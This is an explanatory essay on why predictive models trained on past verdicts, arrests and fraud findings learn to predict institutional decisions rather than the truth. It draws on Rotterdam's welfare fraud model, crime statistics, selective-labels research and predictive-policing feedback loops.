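# AI trained on past verdicts: predicting decisions instead of finding the truth

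## Past decisions as training labels, and the truth they stand in for

Courts, police forces and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide whom to investigate, whom to release before trial and whose claim to pay. Developers train these models on past cases, each usually labeled with the institution's own decision, such as an arrest, a conviction, a finding of fraud or a refusal. An independent record of what happened seldom exists. The model therefore learns to predict the institution's decisions, including any systematic errors in them.

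From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model of this kind to look for fraud among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the trained model, its code and its training data, and published an unusually full account of how it worked. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture, using data on people whom city staff had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The model gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1 based on 315 pieces of information, including age, languages spoken and caseworkers' remarks on the person's appearance. In an average year, the city picked about 1,000 of the highest scorers for investigation.

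Dutch law requires people on welfare to report changes in their finances or living situation, and in that data set the city labeled both deliberate and accidental breaches as fraud. A mother who forgot to mention that her son had moved back in would get the same label as a man who hid a second income. "Yes fraud" meant only that an official had investigated someone and recorded a breach.

Rotterdam used supervised learning, a standard way of building predictive models. Each past case is a row of *features* (the 315 pieces of information) and a *label* (fraud or no fraud, written as 1 or 0). A *loss function* measures the gap between the model's score and the label, and training adjusts the model to make the total loss over all past cases as small as possible. One common loss, for a score p, is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0, so a confident wrong score produces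 a large loss. Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 small decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones.

"Errors" here means disagreements with the label. Suppose 100 past recipients look the same on every feature, and caseworkers labeled 30 of them "fraud." The score with the lowest loss is 0.30, whether 15 of the 100 had broken any rule or 45 had, because the loss depends on the caseworkers' labels and not on what the recipients did.

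Developers may accept labels like this because the data is already available. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose what to predict, and found that they made do with the data they had. Validity, meaning whether the chosen quantity captures what one cares about, was one of five criteria they tried to meet, along with simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. The interviews did not cover courts or benefit offices, but an agency whose database already has a column headed "fraud" may be tempted to use it as the label.

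The *true state* is the fact that a decision is supposed to settle, such as whether the recipient in Rotterdam had broken the rules. The *recorded outcome* is what the institution decided or logged. The *target* is the quantity the developers want to predict, whichever label stands in for it. An *outcome-trained model* is trained on recorded outcomes as labels, so it predicts what the institution would record.

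*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on algorithm-assisted decisions, uses Y* for the quantity decision-makers care about and Y for the recorded stand-in. Developers normally test a model on past cases held back from training, but those cases are also labeled with Y. If a model matches 95% of those labels, it predicts the record well, but the test doesn't show how well the record matches Y*. More held-back data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it doesn't include Y* either.

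One check that Guerdan and colleagues recommend is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Alexandra Chouldechova and co-workers. Evaluators imagine that the model predicts the label perfectly and consider which concerns would remain. In Rotterdam, a perfect model would have predicted every entry a caseworker made, but it would still have grouped forgetful people with dishonest ones and reproduced any mistake that caseworkers made regularly.

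### From a crime to a label

Suppose one man assaults another outside a bar. Several people have to act in turn before the assault can appear in a data set as "convicted", and many cases end at each stage.

Many crimes are missing from police records because no one reports them. The U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics uses a household survey to estimate what share is reported, asking people about crimes against them whether or not they told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) puts that share at 48% for violent victimizations and 30% for property victimizations. It was 73% for robbery and 24% for rape or sexual assault. Some people don't report crimes because they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble, or don't expect the police to help, so unreported crimes differ in kind from reported ones.

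The survey is also an imperfect measure. Its figure for rape and sexual assault had been 46% a year earlier. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, estimate 8.2 million violent victimizations for 2024 using a redesigned questionnaire. The old questionnaire had produced an estimate of 6.7 million for the same year.

Then the police have to find a suspect. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), they cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, either by arrest or by "exceptional means", which covers cases such as those where the suspect has died. The FBI's count of violent crime excludes simple assault. If the survey figures exclude it too, the share of violent crimes reported to police rises to about 60%. Multiplying the reporting and clearance rates suggests that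 police clear fewer than three in ten of these violent crimes and about one in twenty property crimes. These figures are rough because the two sources cover different years and slightly different offences.

An arrest also adds a name to the record, which a report may lack, and it may be the wrong name. Whom officers arrest depends partly on where they patrol and whom they stop. Police activity affects even the count of offences, and the UK's Office for National Statistics calls police recorded crime figures "better indicators of police activity than crime trends".

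The best figures for the next stage are British. Police in England and Wales recorded about 4.4 million offences against individual or corporate victims in the year to March 2026, and the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that 7.3% had led to a charge or summons. Police closed 40.9% without identifying a suspect. Another 39.0% ended in "evidential difficulties", which includes cases where the victim did not want to go on. The charge rate for rape was 3.4%, partly because rape investigations that end in a charge take a median of 438 days, so a recent case with no charge may still lead to one.

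The charge rate also depends on the institution. It fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022. The proportion of suspects who were guilty is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in that time, yet a model trained on charges from the first period would predict far more charges than one trained on the second. In addition, 12.6% of charges in these cases were for a different offence from the one police had originally recorded.

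Most convictions come from a guilty plea. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* reports that 97.7% of 66,662 federal cases in fiscal 2025 ended in a guilty plea rather than a trial. A plea bargain replaces the testing of evidence at trial. The ABA Journal's *Plea bargaining reform urged by ABA task force in new report* reports that an American Bar Association task force found that defendants who pleaded guilty received seven years less on average than those who went to trial, and concluded that plea bargaining often coerces innocent people into pleading guilty. Part of the gap may come from differences between the cases, since people facing more serious charges may be more willing to risk a trial, but a gap close to that size gives an innocent defendant a reason to plead guilty. According to Rutgers Law School, the task force's principles also call for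 an end to using bail or pretrial detention to induce pleas. Where prosecutors use detention that way, a conviction partly reflects whether the defendant was held before trial.

### Verdicts and standards of proof

The few defendants who go to trial receive a verdict on whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is a narrower question than whether they did it. Jurors who think it 80% likely that a man committed an assault will ordinarily have to acquit him. Another jury may acquit someone who was plainly in a different city at the time. Both cases enter the data as "not guilty", so the label doesn't distinguish a defendant who probably did it from one who plainly didn't.

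An acquittal is therefore not a finding of innocence. A civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, could hold the first man liable for the same blow on the same evidence, and neither court would have made a mistake. The label depends partly on the standard of proof, so if a legislature lowered that standard, some labels would change even though the facts of the cases had not.

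The criminal standard of proof is high in order to protect innocent people, which means some guilty people are acquitted. A developer who codes "not guilty" as "innocent" labels those guilty people as innocent in the training data. One can still argue that the verdict is the right thing to predict, since the law acts on it.

### From a benefit claim to a label

Fewer people handle a benefit claim than a criminal case. People who qualify but never apply do not appear in the records. Some applicants are refused because a document is missing, and the refusal is recorded whether or not they qualified. Unlike a criminal defendant, a claimant often has to prove their case, so a denial may mean only that they did not show they were entitled to the benefit.

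Before a person can get a fraud label, somebody also has to pick them for a check. Rotterdam picked people at random, through thematic studies of particular groups (such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood), from anonymous tips and, once the model existed, by its scores. Lighthouse Reports found that the training data included cases from all these routes. Picking people by the model's scores creates a *feedback loop*, in which the model's decisions produce the records the city next trains it on.

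The resulting training data did not represent the city's recipients well. About half the people in it had been found to have done something illegal, compared with about 21% in a sample that the city had drawn at random. It included only 52 recipients under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have included about 880, even though age had the most weight in the scores. The 21% figure is the better estimate of how common breaches were, because officials did not choose whom to check, but it still counts findings, which depend on officials' judgement of what counts as a breach.

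Such findings can also be reconsidered later. In 2023 the Dutch benefits agency UWV reopened 460 closed fraud cases, in which people had paid fines, lost benefits or been ordered to repay money. The agency had used illegally collected data on visitors to its websites in its fraud algorithm, and it wanted to find out whether the algorithm had been decisive in declaring those people guilty, according to NL Times' *Benefits agency re-examining 460 fraud cases over illegally collected data* (2023). A "fraud" label may therefore still be provisional years later, although reopening a case does not show that the original finding was false. A model already trained on the label will not change unless somebody corrects the data and retrains the model.

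### What "truth" can mean here

Whether one man struck another outside a bar is a *past fact*. It was already true or false before anyone investigated, and a camera may have recorded what happened.

Whether a woman is entitled to a benefit is a question about the *correct application of law*. The answer depends on facts, such as who lives in her flat, and on whether the rules make those people a single household. Two officials can agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer, so checking such a label requires a second competent reading of the rules, however well the facts are established. Guerdan and colleagues divide prediction tasks into future events, subjective human annotations and factual information. Entitlement falls somewhere between the last two.

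At a hearing, nobody can know whether a defendant will reoffend, because that depends on future events. Afterwards, the authorities learn of only some offences. The best-known data set in this field comes from Broward County, Florida, and concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants for risk. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, points out that the data set's labels record re-arrest, although the outcome of interest is reoffending. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) tests a fairness method on the same data but includes the results only as a technical comparison, warning that no reliable ground truth exists for them.

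People dispute whether some decisions, such as the length of a prison sentence, have a correct answer apart from what the judge decides. U.S. federal judges consult detailed guidelines, but the Supreme Court has interpreted these as advisory, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* explains, so a judge may lawfully give 60 months where a colleague would have given 72. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have a right answer, which a good enough judge could find. H. L. A. Hart thought that judges have discretion where the rules don't settle a case. On Hart's view, if a model predicts 60 months, there is no correct sentence apart from the judge's decision to compare that prediction with.

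Criminal sentences can still be systematically wrong. Lighthouse Reports cites studies in which Hispanic defendants in the United States received longer terms than white defendants for comparable crimes. We can see that something is wrong without knowing the right sentence for either group, and a model trained on those terms would probably repeat the difference.

### Five sources of target variable bias

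Systematic differences between Y* and Y go by the name *target variable bias* in Guerdan and colleagues' framework, which traces them to five sources.

The simplest problem is *outcome measurement error*, where the label measures the true state inaccurately. For example, re-arrest is used as a stand-in for reoffending, but if police arrest Black and white offenders at different rates for the same conduct, the label will be wrong more often for one group. How much these errors harm a model depends on whether they are random or vary with the features of the case.

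*Intervention effects* arise when the decision itself changes the outcome. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment, meant to estimate the danger to a child before the county intervenes. But the county did intervene in many of the past cases, and where its help worked, no harm followed. A model trained on those cases as if they were low-risk will underestimate the danger to the children who would benefit most from help, as Amanda Coston and colleagues have demonstrated.

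*Selective labels* exist only for the cases that the institution chose to investigate, release or approve. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. These missing outcomes matter most when the judge's choices followed a pattern, a problem called *selection bias*. If judges used to refuse bail to nearly all young men from one district, the few they released are an unrepresentative sample for predicting how the rest would behave. Models of re-arrest perform worse on groups to whom courts historically denied bail. Rotterdam's welfare office had the same problem with its 52 recipients under 27.

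*Confounding* comes from information that the decision-maker saw but the file doesn't include. Suppose a judge releases a defendant partly because his mother and employer are in the courtroom, and suppose that people with such support are also less likely to offend again. A model that has only his age and criminal record will associate the good result with those, and will recommend release for the next man with the same file but no such support. Standard statistical corrections cannot fully fix this, because they need the missing variable.

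Measurement error is the only one of the framework's five problems that applies everywhere. The other four arise where the decision influences the outcome, as in bail but not in guessing the calories in a meal. Past facts do not fit this division well. Checking a benefit recipient in the autumn cannot change whether they hid income last spring, but fraud models still suffer from selective labels and selection bias, because a case gets a label only if someone checks it, and officials choose whom to check.

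## What a model learns from wrong, biased and missing labels

A model trained on recorded outcomes learns how often the institution records a positive outcome for each kind of case, which can differ from the true rate. In welfare fraud, for example, let x be everything in a recipient's file, and let p(x) be the probability that a recipient with file x actually broke the rules. The office can miss fraud or record fraud that didn't happen, so let q1(x) be the probability that it records fraud when such a recipient broke the rules, and q0(x) the probability that it records fraud when the recipient did not.

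A fraud label can come about in two ways. Either the recipient broke the rules and the office recorded it, with probability q1(x)p(x), or the recipient kept to the rules and the office recorded fraud anyway, with probability q0(x)[1 − p(x)]. Adding these and collecting the terms in p(x) gives m(x), the share of recipients with file x who have a fraud label:

m(x) = q0(x) + [q1(x) − q0(x)] p(x)

This share is the score with the lowest log loss, for the same reason that 100 identical files with 30 fraud labels got a score of 0.30. Given enough data and a flexible enough form, a model's scores therefore approach m(x), not p(x). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derived the same formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* and built a general theory of wrong labels on it.

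Suppose the office records 80% of real breaches (q1) and wrongly records fraud for 5% of honest recipients (q0). Someone who certainly broke the rules gets a score of 0.80, someone who certainly did not gets 0.05, and someone with an even chance gets 0.425. Anyone who knew both rates could convert a score m back into the true probability p, since p = (m − q0)/(q1 − q0). But the office's records don't contain either rate, because working them out requires knowing who broke the rules. If q1 and q0 are equal, the labels carry no information about who did.

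Wrongful labels matter most when the offence is rare. If 1% of recipients cheat, and the office catches half of them but also wrongly records fraud for 1% of the honest ones, then about two-thirds of all fraud labels belong to honest people. Developers can sometimes trade one kind of error for the other. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions instead of arrests as labels, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. It accepts that the labels will miss undetected crimes and crimes that never led to a conviction. This choice lowers both q0 and q1.

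### When the ranking of cases survives

Many agencies use scores only to rank cases, as Rotterdam did when it picked about 1,000 of its highest scorers each year. If q1 and q0 are the same for everybody and q1 is larger, the gap between two people's scores is (q1 − q0) times the gap between their true probabilities. The wrong scores therefore still rank people correctly, and the office would investigate the same 1,000 people as with perfect labels.

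This fails when the rates depend on the case. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two districts commit some offence, and that the police detect 30% of offenders in the first district and 60% in the second, and never accuse an innocent person. A model that takes the district as an input gives people scores of 6% in the first and 12% in the second, entirely because of the difference in detection. If offending in the first district rose to 30%, its residents' scores would be only 9%, and the model would still rank them below residents of the second district, where fewer people offend.

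In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) apply this one-sided version of the formula to re-arrest, where the score is the true chance of reoffending multiplied by the chance of detection. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists". On two real criminal justice datasets, they found that even a small bias in the labels could cast doubt on conclusions about whether a risk score was fair.

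In the example of the two districts, knowing where someone lives improves the model's predictions of the label but worsens its predictions of offending. Leaving information out can therefore help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common advice to give the algorithm all available data.

*Label noise* here means errors unrelated to the features of the case, and *label bias* means errors that depend on who the person is or what kind of case it is. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) formally defines label bias as a difference between groups in how often the label matches the truth. In the two districts, the labels are right for 86% and 92% of people. The definition is a little too narrow, because it misses the bias when an office overlooks fraud in one group and invents it equally often in another. Li and her co-authors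 point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because the test requires knowing the truth.

Such bias has several causes. A developer may use a label as a stand-in for something else, as when an American health algorithm used patients' past costs to measure their need for care. Black patients had often incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked healthier white patients above sicker Black ones. An instrument may also be less accurate for some people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. If a label is a human judgement, it can also reflect the prejudices of whoever made it.

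Menon and colleagues proved that label errors don't change how cases are ranked if the errors are most common in borderline cases and become rarer as the truth becomes clearer, given a further condition on how the rates of the two kinds of error differ. Judges who err mainly in close cases might meet these conditions. The conditions fail when police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, because a person's chance of detection then depends on their address.

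### Perfect agreement with imperfect verdicts

Wrong labels also distort the tests that developers use to compare models. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. The courts acquit 20 of the guilty defendants and convict 45 of the innocent ones, so 65 verdicts are wrong. If a benchmark uses these verdicts as its answer key, a model that judges every defendant's guilt correctly scores 93.5%, while a model that reproduces every verdict, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

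| Model | Agreement with the verdicts | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every verdict | 100% | 93.5% |
| Always finds the truth | 93.5% | 100% |
| Acquits everyone | 87.5% | 90% |

The model that is never wrong comes second to the model that copies every verdict, including the 65 wrong ones, because the benchmark would count each of the 65 corrections as a mistake.

Less extreme scores are hard to interpret too. A model that matches 96% of the verdicts disagrees with the court in 40 cases. The model is right 97.5% of the time if the court was wrong in all 40, but only 89.5% of the time if the court was right in all 40. Either way, it repeats at least 25 of the court's 65 errors, because it disagrees with the court only 40 times. Any model that matches more than 93.5% of the verdicts on this benchmark must repeat some of the court's errors.

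Models can reproduce only errors that follow some pattern in the case files. If the 45 wrongful convictions were randomly distributed among innocent defendants, no model could identify them from the files. If most of them rested on a single eyewitness, a model could raise its score by predicting convictions in such cases.

In simulations and tests on real data, Li and colleagues found that when labels were biased, comparing error rates between groups could make the wrong group look disadvantaged and mislead a developer choosing between two models.

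### When errors average out and when they grow

Suppose 100 recipients all hid the same kind of second income, and their files show this plainly. Officials make random mistakes 20% of the time, so about 80 of the recipients have a fraud label and 20 do not. A model trained on these labels gives each recipient a score of about 0.80. If scores above 0.5 count as fraud, the model classifies all 100 correctly, because it in effect takes a majority vote of the officials' past decisions.

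Now take 100 honest recipients with irregular wages, a type of case that officials misread 60% of the time. About 60 of them have a fraud label, so the model gives each recipient a score of 0.60 and classifies all 100 as fraud, raising the error rate from the officials' 60% to 100%.

Menon and colleagues proved that the best yes/no model for predicting labels that contain errors is also the best one for predicting whether the person did it, provided that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the file, is the same whether or not the person did it, and stays below one half. They also ran a test on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels most often for the digits that were easiest to confuse. A simple linear model still classified 94% of new images correctly when 30% of the training labels were flipped, and 83% when 39% were flipped.

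The condition that errors be equally likely in both directions is hard for courts and welfare offices to meet. If an office misses more than half of all breaches and never accuses an honest person, even someone who certainly cheated scores below one half, so the model answers "no fraud" for everybody. With the earlier rates of 80% and 5%, the model answers "fraud" only when the true probability is above 60%.

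The result also depends on using a cutoff of one half. An office might want to check anyone with more than a 10% chance of having broken the rules. If 5% of labels are wrong in each direction, someone whose true probability is 10% gets a score of 14%, and if 20% are wrong, they get 26%. To apply its rule consistently, the office would have to know the error rate for each type of case.

Averaging out random errors also takes data. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much information a label carries by dividing the distance of the label's probability from 50% by the distance of the true probability from 50%. When the truth is certain, this ratio is 0.6 for labels with 20% random errors and 0.1 for labels with 45%. By their bounds, the weaker labels require about 36 times as many cases for the same precision.

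More data doesn't help with kinds of case where most of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues proved that if a tenth of cases are like this, no method that uses only those labels can guarantee an error rate less than five percentage points above the best possible. Guessing at random in the affected cases would add roughly the same amount of error. They also showed that training as if the labels were correct comes close to the best guarantee available. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves a similar lower bound, proportional to the amount of error in the labels.

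Li and her co-authors found that collecting more labels could make a model more biased. Extra cases reduce the effects of chance, so the model fits the biased pattern more closely.

Some evidence suggests that real decisions contain errors that average out. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to predict what bail judges would decide and concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal. If this noise is unrelated to the recorded facts, a model trained on many judges' decisions will leave it out, but it will still reproduce habits that most judges share.

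All these results concern models whose only information about the cases comes from the labels. Language models also have information from other sources, and experiments are needed to find out whether they still copy such errors.

### Cases with no label

The formula assumes that every case has a label, even if it is wrong. Selective labels break that assumption. For example, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detention before trial hides the outcomes that bail tools predict. In medicine, only the patients whom doctors send for a definitive test receive a definitive diagnosis, and statisticians have studied this problem as *verification bias* since at least the 1980s, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the selective labels problem for machine learning in *The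 Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which also proposes a way around it using differences between lenient and strict decision-makers.

Missing labels do little harm if the decision-maker relied on nothing relevant outside the file and every type of case had some chance of receiving a label. Released defendants can then stand in for detained ones with the same file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results under these conditions, but only a range of possible answers when a judge has seen facts that the file omits. The second condition fails if judges always detain a certain type of defendant. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the files omit nothing relevant.

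In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. Loan officers had decided all the past applications. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records for loans that officers had refused and the model would have approved.

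Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications were such refusals. If all 100 applicants would have repaid, the model was right and the officers were wrong each time. If all would have defaulted, the reverse is true. The difference between the model's error rate and the officers' could therefore lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, and a larger data set of the same kind would not narrow that range.

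An experiment can show whether an AI system's advice reduces people's errors, even though nobody sees what the refused applicants would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour was commenting on, assign the advice at random and compare the decisions people make with and without it. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of would-be defaulters, so if the advised officers approve ten fewer of them, they must have refused ten more. The experiment does not show exactly how well the AI system would do alone.

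Missing labels can make a model reverse the prejudice of the people who chose the cases instead of repeating it, as Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. In the setting they analyse, police officers search pedestrians who seem likely to be carrying contraband, judging partly by behaviour that the data don't record. Prejudiced officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than white ones.

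In a hypothetical example, 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians look the same in the recorded data. In each group, 20 behave suspiciously, and 10 of those carry contraband. Of the 80 who behave normally, 4 carry contraband, so the true rate is 14% in both groups. Officers search only the suspicious white pedestrians but every Black pedestrian. The model's scores then depend on what the developer trains the model to predict.

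| What the model predicts | Score for white pedestrians | Score for Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 50% | 14% |
| Whether officers searched the person | 20% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting everyone unsearched as innocent | 10% | 14% |

A model trained only on the searches favours Black pedestrians, because officers searched them indiscriminately and mostly found nothing. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. The other two models reproduce the officers' prejudice. Many fraud data sets resemble the last row, because an office may record people it never investigated as "no fraud".

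Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They simulated different degrees of prejudice by deleting some searches, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the file. As the simulated prejudice against Black pedestrians grew, the model that predicted contraband among those searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of the scores, while each of the other two methods placed more of them there.

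Bias reversal doesn't make the scores accurate. In the example, the white pedestrians' score of 50% is more than three times the true rate. The argument also assumes that officers record search results honestly, so it doesn't cover planted or ignored evidence. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) examines the same choice of prediction target in hiring. It finds that once the earlier recruiter's prejudice passes a certain level, the firm profits more from predicting the recruiter's decisions than from predicting how well the people hired would perform.

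Selection can also make guilt look more common than it is. Suppose a guilty person is twice as likely to enter the training data as an innocent person with the same file. This doubles the odds of guilt in the data, so a true probability of 20% becomes a score of 33%. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, by Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, shows how such distortions pass into a model's predictions and confirms the result by distorting the COMPAS data in this way. An auditor can detect the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes, but only if the outcomes come from an undistorted sample.

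About half of the cases in Rotterdam's training data were breaches, compared with 21% in the random sample, so the training data overstated the odds of a breach nearly fourfold. Some of that gap may be harmless. If officials chose people using only facts in the file, such as age or type of household, they changed the mix of files without changing how often people with a given file had broken the rules. Choosing people based on tips and hunches can distort the model's scores, because it relies on information that isn't in the file. If the whole gap came from tips and hunches and affected everyone equally, a recipient with a 10% chance of having broken the rules would score about 30%.

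### Feedback loops

How an agency uses its records determines whether a feedback loop preserves or corrects an old pattern. Suppose 10% of recipients in each of two groups commit fraud, and the agency happens to start with 600 investigations in group A and 400 in group B. It finds 60 frauds in A and 40 in B.

If the office allocates next year's investigations in proportion to the frauds found, it again sends 60% to group A and finds about the same numbers. The original split continues although nothing about the groups justifies it. If the office sends all its investigators to the group with the higher count, it finds 100 frauds in A and none in B, and it will never collect evidence that could change its mind. But if it divides the number of frauds by the number of investigations, it gets 10% for both groups (60 out of 600 and 40 out of 400) and learns that they have the same fraud rate.

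The hit rate per investigation is a fair comparison only if officials picked people in much the same way in both groups. In the last example, white and Black pedestrians carried contraband at equal rates, but searches found it on 50% of the white people searched and 14% of the Black people searched. The office also has to keep checking both groups. By chance, it might find 63 frauds in A and 37 in B. If it then investigated only A because of the higher hit rate, it would be locked in again, with no new results from B to correct the difference.

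Predictive policing is the best-studied case of such a loop. Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), studied drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. They found that drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

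Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces, on Oakland's records for every day of 2011. The algorithm is based on models of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in that place for a while. Its forecasts would have sent extra police to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. Lum and Isaac wrote that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

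To test for a feedback loop, they assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data for the following days. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop could develop but not how strong it would be in a real city. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had supplied to a police force, and reports the company's reply that its algorithm contains no data on race. That reply doesn't answer the findings, since the algorithm in the study used no data on race either. The survey estimates may also be inaccurate for a single city. HRDAG, the group behind the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the loop does not depend on those estimates,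 and that the algorithm would make even representative data unrepresentative over time.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically. Its model has one police officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls, in which each colour stands for the crimes recorded in one area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

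When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which need not be one half. The distribution of that value depends only on the starting numbers of balls. An urn that starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones settles at 60% red on average, but individual runs vary widely. An urn that starts with 600 and 400 nearly always settles close to 60%. A large historical record therefore preserves the old split almost exactly, as in the example of the 600 and 400 investigations.

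Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. Suppose a visit to area A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time. If the officer divides the days equally, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains, so its share of the urn rises and the officer goes there more often. However the days are split, B's share of the new balls is larger than its share of the urn, so its share keeps rising until practically every patrol goes to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 52% of them there.

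Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come in from both areas wherever the officer is, but they do not remove it. Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in area A and 30% in the other area, and reported and discovered crimes have equal weight. Area A should get 25% of the patrols, but by the formula in Ensign and colleagues it ends up with about 18%. Their calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, but victims report some kinds of crime far more often than others.

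Their remedy is to leave some of the crimes that officers discover out of the training data. If 90% of patrols go to area A and the rest go to B, the police should leave out 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. This cancels the effect of the extra patrols, much as dividing by the number of investigations does in the fraud example. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction.

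Ensign and colleagues tested the ordinary and corrected urns on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, using the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. The first area had 609 past incidents and the second had 379, while estimates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of patrols. With discovered crimes only, the ordinary urn eventually sent every patrol to the first area, while the corrected urn settled near the right share. They also simulated a year of PredPol's algorithm 300 times. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right share, but with the correction they fluctuated around it. These simulations assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. The correction may not work if officers search harder in one area than in the other.

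Lending can produce a similar loop even if nobody changes their behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a simple example in which every applicant would repay a loan. Nine-tenths of applicants belong to one group and a tenth to another, and the lender's first model slightly favours the smaller group. Its single adjustable weight sets how strongly it favours that group. Only the smaller group gets loans, and when the lender retrains the model on their repayments, the weight rises to the highest value the lender allows. The same training on every applicant's outcome would have reduced it to zero.

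## How often courts and tribunals are wrong

The harm from training on verdicts depends on how many are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Researchers can't learn either from court records, so they have compared decisions with outside evidence, such as old DNA samples or a second opinion on the same case. Each comparison covers a narrow class of cases and misses some kinds of error.

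US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia once put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. The calculation divided the exonerations known at the time, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. It therefore counted every undiscovered mistake as a correct verdict.

### Exonerations from death row

A better estimate requires a group of convictions in which most mistakes are eventually discovered. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, chose US death sentences. These make up less than 0.1% of prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly. Most other convictions follow a guilty plea, and few of those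 are reviewed at all.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began by the end of 2004. That share underestimates the rate of false convictions. Exoneration took ten years on average, and many of the prisoners had been sentenced only recently. More than a third had also left death row, usually after being resentenced to life in prison, and prisoners no longer facing execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those still on death row.

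Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial before it ends, and they deal with it by *survival analysis*. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues used a standard version, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each point in time it divides the new exonerations, d, by the number of prisoners still under threat of execution, n. The estimated share exonerated by time t is then

1 − (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)…

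with one bracket for each point up to t. Suppose 1,000 people arrive on death row and 10 win exoneration in the first decade. Courts then move 500 to life sentences, and 10 of the remaining 490 win exoneration in the second decade. The simple share is 2%, but the estimator gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%. In effect, it assumes that the 500 would have won exoneration at the same rate as the others if they had stayed.

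On the real data, the estimate reached 4.1% at 21.4 years after conviction, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

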